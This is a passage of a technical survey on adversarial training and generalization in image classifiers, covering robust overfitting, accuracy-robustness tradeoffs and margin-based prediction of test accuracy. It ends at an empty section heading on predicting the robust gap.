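"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" explains the difference between standard and robust generalization with a simple model. Each of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and an example x with label y equals yθ plus random noise. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ up to roughly d^(1/4). When d is large and σ is near this limit, the noise hides the signal in any single entry.

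A single training example is nevertheless enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier uses the weights w = yx. When it scores a new example, the signal adds up to about d over all d entries, while the noise largely cancels.

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise does not cancel in this norm because every noisy weight increases it. If w is the average of yx over n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so the attacker can lower the score by roughly εdσ/√n. To keep this below the score of d, n must be at least about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.

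Schmidt and colleagues also prove that, up to a factor of log d, no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer examples. Below that number, the expected robust error is about 50%, no better than always predicting the same label. In this model, robustness therefore requires more data whatever class of functions the algorithm searches, and adversarial training cannot make up for a sample that is too small.

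The effect depends on the data. In a second model, where every input value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, which may be why the robust generalization gap there is small. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to their MNIST networks, they needed far fewer images to make them robust.

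### Robust overfitting

The robust gap also depends on when training stops. Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit the data completely without harm to their test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training. Robust test error falls sharply just after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and then it rises for the rest of training. They call this robust overfitting. These are their results for ℓ∞ attacks:

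| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The third column is slightly optimistic because the test set was used to choose when to stop training, but the bias is small. Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, set aside 1,000 training images, and stopped when the robust error on these was lowest. The robust test error was then 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best stopping point chosen on the test set.

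This is the strongest evidence against premise 4 for the robust gap. The robust training loss keeps falling while the test error rises, so the network is getting closer to the required label throughout the balls around its training examples. If satisfying this constraint regularized the network, robust error on new images should fall too.

None of the other regularizers matched early stopping, which alone gave a robust test error of 46.9%. At the end of training, the error was 53.0% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, 55.2% with an ℓ2 penalty, 49.1% with mixup (training on blends of two images) and 48.8% with cutout (masking a random patch of each image). Larger networks reached lower robust error, but at every width it rose again with further training.

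Only extra data clearly outperformed early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the robust error fell to 40.2% at its lowest point in training, though it fluctuated widely and averaged 47.1% at the end. The improvement fits the sample-size explanation. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still reports the same overfitting in a family of methods that protect against shifts in the whole data distribution.

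### Boundary thickness

If the constraint on the balls does not determine the robust gap, some other property of the boundary might. Yang, Khanna and colleagues propose boundary thickness in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. They consider the straight line between a training image that the network assigns to class i and an adversarial version of it that the network assigns to class j. At each point on the line, g is the probability of class i minus that of class j. The boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line on which g lies between two chosen values, averaged over many such pairs. Their measurements used the values 0 and 0.75.

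Thickness equals the instance-space margin for a linear support vector machine, given suitable choices of the two values, but the two quantities generally differ. For a linear classifier with two classes, g reaches 0.75 when the score is ln 7, or about 1.95, so the thickness is about 1.95/‖w‖₂. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it. Thickness therefore measures how gradually confidence changes with distance, which is closer to the smoothness that Wen and colleagues observed than to an instance-space margin.

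Yang, Khanna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time: the initial learning rate, an ℓ1 penalty, an ℓ2 penalty, early stopping or cutout. All five could make the boundary thicker, and thicker boundaries were associated with higher robust test accuracy and a smaller robust gap. The average margin, which they estimated along the direction of an attack, did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The smallest margin was almost zero in every network because some images lay extremely close to the boundary.

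These are correlations among networks that differ in how strongly they were regularized, so a thicker boundary may be an effect of regularization rather than the cause of the smaller gap. A thicker boundary is also not enough for robustness. Thickening it without adversarial training, by blending training images with pure noise, raised accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 from 2.0% to only 11.7%.

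### The images that networks memorize

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, connect robust overfitting to particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. Under adversarial training, when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 (after 100 passes through the data), robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change, and under ordinary training the test accuracy fell only slightly.

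The effect grew with ε, and logistic regression suggests why. An attack causes the largest increases in loss and in influence on the weights for examples near the boundary, which include outliers and mislabeled images.

Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks fit hard images only by memorizing them. Removing these images improved robustness, but it is hard to know how many to remove. Their method keeps them and instead trains the network to be less certain about the labels of harder images. On this evidence, the ε-ball constraint increases the pressure to memorize, but if the regularization argument were right, it would leave less room for memorizing.

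### The robust gap in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually measure the robust gap in accuracy with a ten-step attack, as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) does. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks networks by test accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a well-known 2019 model reaches 59.53%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists RobustBench results of 66.1%, 70.7% and 71.1% for three later models. That list is short, so the current record may be higher.

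These figures do not include training accuracy, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the robust gap of the model with 71.1% robust accuracy is at most 28.9 points, compared with about 50 for the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained in 2018. Robust accuracy is still well below clean accuracy, and highly robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a loss of 4.6 to 15.1 points for the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks, relative to the median ordinary model.

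Much of the progress came from more data and larger networks. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which a very large network trained without images from a generative model reached 57.2%, while smaller networks trained with a million such images reached 60.7% to 61.4%. The training methods also differ, so the extra images may not account for the whole difference. For comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 with a fast form of adversarial training.

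Jin and colleagues also measured the gap on both sides. Their method adds a penalty that reduces correlations among a network's weights. They derive it from a bound on robust error that, for fixed weights, grows with ε. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they report:

| Weight of the penalty | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap (points) | Test accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
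| 0 (standard adversarial training) | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

The first three numerical columns come from a 20-step attack. Even the network without the penalty has a gap of only 9.56 points, probably because training stopped well before it had fitted the training set under attack. The penalty almost halves this gap, but about two thirds of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy. The network with the smallest gap has the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.6 points below standard adversarial training. The network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy has a gap of 8.17 points, the widest of the five trained with the penalty.

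## When the constraint raises or lowers clean accuracy

Regularization raises accuracy when it lowers variance by more than it raises bias. Researchers can measure both by training several networks on different samples of the same data and averaging their predictions for each test image. With squared error, bias is the average squared distance between this average prediction and the true label. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. The two add up to the test error.

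Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured bias and variance on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They split the training set in two, trained a wide 28-layer network on each half, and varied the ℓ∞ limit ε from 0 to 20/255. Bias rose steadily with ε and was always the larger part of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest ε at which the network misclassified more than 2% of the training images under attack. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, on ten classes of ImageNet, and when training stopped early.

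This fits poorly with the regularization argument. When ε is below the variance peak, the network satisfies the constraint at nearly every training image, yet both bias and variance rise with ε. Variance falls only once the network can no longer satisfy the constraint everywhere, and by then bias grows more than variance falls.

The rise in variance does not seem to require an adversarial attack. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced the attack with random noise, as long as they drew new noise at every training step. When they added noise to the images once and kept it fixed, bias and variance both rose steadily. On a simple synthetic dataset, the pattern appeared in ten or more dimensions but not in five or fewer, so two-dimensional drawings of winding decision boundaries are a poor guide to it.

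Based on these measurements, a constraint that mainly reduces variance helps little when the network is large and data are plentiful. It helps more when data are scarce, or when it is weak enough to add little bias.

### Gains with few training examples

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of three datasets. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually standard training gave higher clean accuracy. They argue that perturbed images act as extra data when there are few training images, provided a good classifier for the task would ignore such perturbations.

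With the full training sets, they also compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with an equal mix of clean and perturbed images:

| Dataset | Attack during training | Ordinary training | Equal mix | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 0.5 | 99.31% | 99.35% | 99.41% |
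| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 20/255 | 92.20% | 92.04% | 91.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

The gains on MNIST are at most 12 digits out of 10,000, which could be chance. The losses on CIFAR-10 are much too large to be chance, except at the smallest ℓ2 radius.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report a different result on MNIST in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. Their adversarially trained network had lower test error than the standard one, especially when data were scarce, and the two errors converged as the sample grew. They attribute the different result to an initialization that made their networks easier to train. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised test error at every sample size they plotted.

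In the Gaussian model that Vilucchio and colleagues analyse, when a noiseless linear rule sets the labels, a linear classifier's clean error is the angle between its learned weights and the true ones, divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 18 degrees, for example, gives an error of 10%. The constraint therefore improves clean accuracy only if it turns the learned weights towards the true ones. The distance of typical inputs from the boundary affects only the robust error.

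Adversarial training does not always help when training data are scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that, with 20 or 50 training examples of bird photographs perturbed by motion blur or lighting changes, a larger training ε raised even the robust error. Adversarial training beat ordinary training only when there were enough examples, and the same happened on CIFAR-10 when the attacker masked part of each image. The gains that Tsipras and colleagues saw may therefore be specific to small changes spread over all the pixels.

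### Gains from weaker forms of the constraint

The best-known improvements in clean accuracy date from 2017 to 2019, and none of the methods that produced them requires the model to classify every point in the perturbation ball around every example correctly.

Virtual adversarial training, by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

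1. Compute the probabilities that the network currently gives to the classes for an input x.
2. Find the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that changes these probabilities most.
3. Penalize the size of that change, averaged over all inputs.

TRADES, which fitted random labels in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, has a penalty of the same form as virtual adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training never uses the true label in its penalty, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues used it mainly for tasks with few labels, where variance is high and a regularizer should do well. On MNIST it beat every contemporary method except a few with more elaborate networks. With an extra term that favours confident predictions, it achieved the best results of its time on partly labelled CIFAR-10 and SVHN data.

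Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to raise clean accuracy when labels were plentiful. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations by their mean and spread over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so normalization shared between them is a compromise. Their method, AdvProp, uses separate normalization layers for adversarial images and shares all other weights. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 points on a version with corrupted images and 7.0 points on one with unusually difficult images. Larger networks gained more than small ones, and one larger than B7 reached 85.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data.

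AdvProp only partly supports the regularization argument. A clean test image passes through normalization layers trained only on clean images, so nothing requires the network to be robust in that configuration. The adversarial images act as additional training data through the shared weights.

The method also takes more compute than ordinary training. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited it to the same compute, it could make only 15 passes through the data with a five-step attack, and its accuracy fell to 66.8%, far below that of the full method.

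Adversarial training has usually been found to raise clean accuracy in language models. *FreeLB* (2019) perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, and minimizes the loss in a neighbourhood of each input. The method set new best results on several language-understanding benchmarks. Text consists of whole words, so an attacker cannot enter a perturbed embedding. Robustness to such perturbations therefore has no direct use, and the method serves only as a regularizer. It is also applied to models already trained on large amounts of text, and Yu and colleagues found that pre-training lowers the bias of adversarially trained image networks.

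### Enlarging the margin without adversarial training

If wide input margins improve generalization by themselves, methods that enlarge them directly should raise accuracy. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a loss that can impose a margin at any layer, including the input, and reports that it gives decision boundaries with better properties than standard losses do.

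Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, found a clear gain in accuracy. Their method runs an attack on each training image, takes the length of the successful perturbation as an estimate of the ℓ2 margin, and rewards longer perturbations. Some of their test results are:

| Dataset and network | Error, ordinary | Error, with margin term | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
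| MNIST, fully connected | 1.79% | 0.90% | 0.76 → 1.90 |
| MNIST, LeNet (small convolutional) | 0.87% | 0.56% | 1.07 → 2.21 |
| MNIST, LiuNet (deeper convolutional) | 0.41% | 0.33% | 1.60 → 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 14.93% | 13.87% | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, LiuNet | 6.25% | 5.85% | 0.15 → 0.29 |

Training accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement came from a narrower gap between training and test accuracy, as expected if the constraint acts as a regularizer. The gain was larger where the ordinary network generalized worse, and it was also large when variance was high. The constrained fully connected network made fewer errors when trained on 20,000 MNIST images than an ordinary one trained on all 60,000. When 55,000 of the 60,000 labels were random, the constrained network's error stayed below 10%, while the ordinary network's exceeded 40%.

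The size of the gain depends on two details of the method, the first of which is how the margin enters the weight updates. Elsayed and colleagues treat the gradient in their margin estimate as a constant, the same shortcut that may have harmed robustness in the comparison by Brooks and colleagues. When Yan and colleagues took this shortcut in their own method, its MNIST error rose from 0.90% to 1.46%, and their version of Elsayed's method had an even higher error.

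The choice of margins to reward also matters. Rewarding every image's margin equally raised the error to 2.26%, higher than with ordinary training. The best results came from rewarding only the smallest margins in each batch and weighting the narrowest most heavily. Enlarging the wrong margins can therefore raise the error, even though each increase makes the network more robust around some image.

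### Data in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that it is for a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, a single weak feature barely predicts the label y. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.054y and standard deviation 0.018, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η, about 0.108, can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is ±1.

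They prove that any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. If it is 99% accurate on clean data, its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. The reason is that attacked examples look exactly like clean examples of the other class:

- Consider an attacked example with true label +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its strong feature points to +1 and its weak features to −1.
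- A clean example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong looks the same. An accurate classifier must answer −1 for it, and so must get the attacked example wrong.
- Attacked examples of this kind are 19 times as common as their clean doubles, because the strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%. Each error on the clean doubles can therefore buy at most 19 times as much robust accuracy.

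A linear classifier trained adversarially on this distribution puts no weight on the weak features and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The lost accuracy is all bias, so more data cannot recover it.

The main question is whether photographs resemble this distribution. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that they do not, because a perturbation too small to see does not change a person's answer, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. The wide separation between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is also evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network that loses those features may not learn others to replace them.

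A proof from October 2026 extends the conflict to a kind of transformer. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies models that read labelled examples of a new task as part of their input and classify a further example without changing their weights. In each task the inputs of a class follow a bell-shaped distribution. With independent features, the best robust classifier gives each feature a weight of

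mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the ℓ2 perturbation radius. This is the formula of a regularized classifier in which the attacker sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 20, and the clean accuracy is 98.7%. With perturbations of length up to 0.2, τ is about 0.094 and the weights become 0.91 and 1.93. Accuracy under attack rises from 67.2% to 82.5%, and clean accuracy falls to 91.8%. If both features had the same variance, τ would shrink both weights by the same factor, so no prediction would change and clean accuracy would not fall.

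Kumano proves that after adversarial training, sufficiently deep linear transformers (which omit softmax from their attention layers) approach the best robust classifier but still lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In experiments with ordinary attention, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on two-class Tiny ImageNet tasks from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

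Other data allow robustness at no cost. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer whose input consists of several patches. One patch carries the signal for the class and the others contain only noise, in directions unrelated to the signal. Let S be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch, d the dimension of a patch and r the perturbation radius as a fraction of the signal's length. If the sample and S are large enough and r is not too large, adversarial training fits the training data almost perfectly, and with high probability

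clean test error ≤ exp(−C d S²)

robust test error ≤ exp(−C d S² (1 − r)²)

for a constant C. The bound on clean error does not depend on r. The bound on robust error grows quickly, though. At r = 1/2 its exponent is a quarter as large, so a clean bound of one in 100 million goes with a robust bound of one in 100.

The attack still changes what the model learns. At moderate radii the attention layer barely trains and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which is good enough here because the signal is easy to find. This setting has no weak but accurate features for an attacker to reverse, and those features cause the conflict in the other two.

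### Why a correct constraint can still hurt

Even without such a conflict, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a small linear regression to give the most direct counterexample to the inference that allowing fewer functions improves generalization.

Suppose the output is a noiseless weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights (1, 0, 2). One training example, (0, 0, 1), has output 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method chooses the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 2). Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes the smallest-norm fit to (0.5, 0.5, 2).

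The new example is correct and rules out only wrong functions. But the first weight moved closer to the truth, from 0 to 0.5, while the second moved away from it. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variances 1 and 10, adding the example raises the expected squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Here the extra data increases the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

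A smaller set of functions therefore does not guarantee anything about which function training picks. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm disappears if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because the learning method's preference for small weights then matches how error is measured. It also disappears once the training examples determine all the weights.

Their 2019 paper shows the same effect in a problem that looks more like adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, flat around each whole number, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. A straight line fits the function at those inputs almost perfectly. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds this line, while robust training must fit a function that is flat around each training point and produces an irregular staircase that predicts badly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, robust training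 recovers the true staircase and predicts better than ordinary training. If the steps have height zero, so that the robust function is also the simple one, robust training predicts better at every sample size.

Here the constraint raises variance because robust functions are more complicated than the ones ordinary training would produce. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training also shrank as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that enough data would close it.

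They tested this with robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. In noiseless linear regression they prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, this never raises the clean error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, ε = 8/255 and a 20-step attack, the results were:

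| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both networks were trained on the extra images. So too little data causes part of the loss, but these results do not show that it causes all of it.

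The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Objects in photographs appear at different angles and positions, so this constraint matches variation in the test images.

### More margin than accuracy can afford

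Another explanation for the loss is that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that this happens along certain adversarial directions and hurts accuracy. An earlier version, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, limits the growth by adding deliberately mislabelled examples during training, and reports notably higher accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found excessive margins and limited them using a second, teacher network.

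If this is right, the benefit that the regularization argument attributes to a margin has a limit. Moving the boundary away from one class may move it into another class's space, and this can happen between training examples, where the ε-balls impose no constraint.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and identified the training images nearest the boundary, meaning correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could cause the network to misclassify. When they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or zero for these images alone, robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose with a suitable choice of reduced perturbation. Reducing the perturbation for the other images removed much of the robustness.

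The constraint therefore seems to lower accuracy on images where it adds almost no robustness. An image whose predicted label changes at a tenth of the required radius is far from satisfying the constraint, so training with the full perturbation distorts the decision boundary around it without making it robust. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that adversarially trained networks memorize hard images.

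Wang and colleagues combine the smaller perturbations with a new penalty. They blend the adversarial versions of two randomly altered copies of an image, and penalize the model when its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two copies. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

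## Whether input margins predict test accuracy

Researchers can test the regularization argument more simply, without changing how they train networks. If a large margin means low effective complexity, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with larger margins should make fewer mistakes on new data. To check this, researchers measure the margins of training images in many trained networks and compare the margins with test accuracy.

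### A benchmark of 550 networks

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) built the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark for tests of this kind. Entrants got trained networks and their training images, but no test images. They had to write a program that computed one number per network to rank the networks by generalization gap.

The benchmark has 550 networks in eight tasks, and the networks within a task were trained on the same images with different architectures and training settings. Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, so ranking networks by generalization gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Task 1, for example, has 96 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differ in depth, width, number of fully connected layers, dropout, weight decay and batch size. Their test accuracies range from 66.8% to 86.3%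 (Mouton, 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*).

The usual measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger margin also has the higher test accuracy and −1 otherwise, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means margins predict the order no better than chance, and 0.24 means about 62% of pairs are in the right order.

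### Margins along the main directions of variation

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) estimated ℓ2 margins on up to 5,000 correctly classified training images per network and ranked the networks by their average margin. Their simplest estimate, also used by Elsayed and colleagues, divides the score difference by the size of its gradient, which would be exact if the scores changed at a constant rate. A more accurate method, adapted from the DeepFool attack, takes a small step towards the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradient there and repeats until the distance stops changing.

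They also measured what they call constrained margins. They computed the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept the first three to eight, depending on the dataset, and searched for the boundary only along these directions. In the simple estimate, they divided by only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions.

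Measuring margins only along directions in which the data vary can reverse a ranking of networks. Suppose images vary mainly along one direction and hardly at all along another, and two networks both have a score difference of 2. In network A, the difference falls by 1 per unit of distance along the main direction and by 10 along the other. In network B, it falls by 2 and 1 respectively. The ordinary margins are 2/√101 ≈ 0.20 for A and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 for B, so B ranks higher. Along the main direction alone, the margins are 2 for A and 1 for B, which puts A ahead.

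The table gives the rank correlation between average margin and test accuracy. The hidden-layer margins are those at the first hidden layer.

| Task | Images | Range of test accuracy | Input margin | Hidden-layer margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 66.8–86.3% | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 2 | SVHN | 70.3–95.1% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | 53.9–67.9% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
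| 5 | CINIC-10 | 25.3–66.7% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 58.4–73.9% | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 44.8–51.8% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 90.4–93.6% | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 84.4–93.1% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

In Task 1, ordinary input margins correctly predict which network has the higher test accuracy in about 51% of the 4,560 pairs, and constrained margins do so in about 90%.

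The ε-ball constraint enlarges the ordinary input margin, which predicts test accuracy poorly. The figures in the table make this margin look more predictive than it is, because they come from the simple estimate. With the more accurate method, its average correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.09, while that of constrained margins rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

The hidden-layer results depend heavily on which layer is used. In Task 4 the correlation was 0.80 at the first hidden layer and 0.11 at the last, but in Task 1 the last layer did better. The best layer isn't known in advance, so the average of 0.51 is somewhat inflated. According to Mouton, the earlier *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) summarized the distribution of margins at three hidden layers with a few statistics and fitted a linear regression to predict the generalization gap.

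A ranking can also succeed by accident, for instance if one training setting affects both margins and accuracy. The competition therefore used a stricter score. It groups networks that share the same values of two settings, such as depth and batch size, and measures how much the order of two networks' margins within a group reveals about the order of their gaps. The final score is the lowest result across all pairs of settings, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the four tasks hidden from entrants, constrained margins averaged 27.0, the competition's winning method 22.9 and ordinary input margins less than 1. Mouton and colleagues did not use those four tasks to develop constrained margins.

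### Where the nearest boundary lies

Mouton and colleagues explain the difference with a finding from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). Realistic images occupy a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black, so an image with a grey border pixel is off the manifold and unlike any test image.

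Stutz and colleagues made a dataset with a known manifold so that they could measure distances from it. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a network with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and then searched for the nearest image that the same font and letter could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

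They then restricted the attack to the manifold by letting it change only the shift, shear, scale and rotation. It still found errors, though with more difficulty. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of these attacks fell along with the test error. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks.

Mouton found a similar pattern in twelve of the benchmark's networks by splitting the shortest perturbations into principal components. The components that explain the first 70% of the variation in the images accounted for about 1% of the perturbation, while those that explain the last 1% of the variation accounted for 40% to 80%. At the boundary, a person could not tell the images found using ordinary margins from the originals, but those found using constrained margins had visible changes, such as a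 faint boot shape over trousers.

This matters for the regularization argument because an ε-ball extends in every direction. For a random point in an ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image, any five chosen directions out of 3,072 account for, on average, only 0.16% of the squared distance from the centre. For 26 directions, the higher estimate of the images' intrinsic dimension, the share is 0.85%. Most of the constraint therefore applies to inputs that never occur as test images. Classifying those inputs correctly can reduce test error only through its effect on the weights that also classify real images.

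Adversarial training can also lower test accuracy. Stutz and colleagues argue that it forces a network to learn seemingly random noise patterns on top of the actual task. On the letter images, it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images as ordinary training to reach the same test accuracy.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A few straight directions are a crude model of the manifold. Mouton and colleagues also measured perturbations in networks without adversarial training, and adversarial training may change where the nearest boundary lies. The best support for the explanation comes from varying the directions. When Mouton and colleagues used later principal components, the correlation with test accuracy fell and became negative in Task 1. As they added more components, the correlation fell towards the one for ordinary input margins.

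### Where constrained margins fail

Constrained margins are hard to compare between networks of different depth. In Task 1, the relationship between margin and test accuracy differs between networks with two and six convolutional layers, so the same margin corresponds to different accuracies. The rank correlation is 0.13 among networks that differ only in width and 0.96 among those that differ only in dropout.

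Task 5 is the clearest failure, with a correlation of 0.23. It differs from Task 4, where the correlation is 0.67, only in that its networks have no batch normalization. In the other tasks that Mouton and colleagues used for development, two to five components worked best. In Task 5 the correlation kept rising as they added components and peaked at only 0.40, with 270 components, and Mouton does not know why.

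The method also assumes that the directions in which images vary most are the ones that matter for the labels. Mouton gives a counterexample in which the first input value is the label, +1 or −1, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The inputs then vary most along the noise direction, which runs parallel to the ideal boundary. Constrained margins are very large and do not reflect how well the classes are separated, while the ordinary margin is correctly 1.

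### Predicting the robust gap

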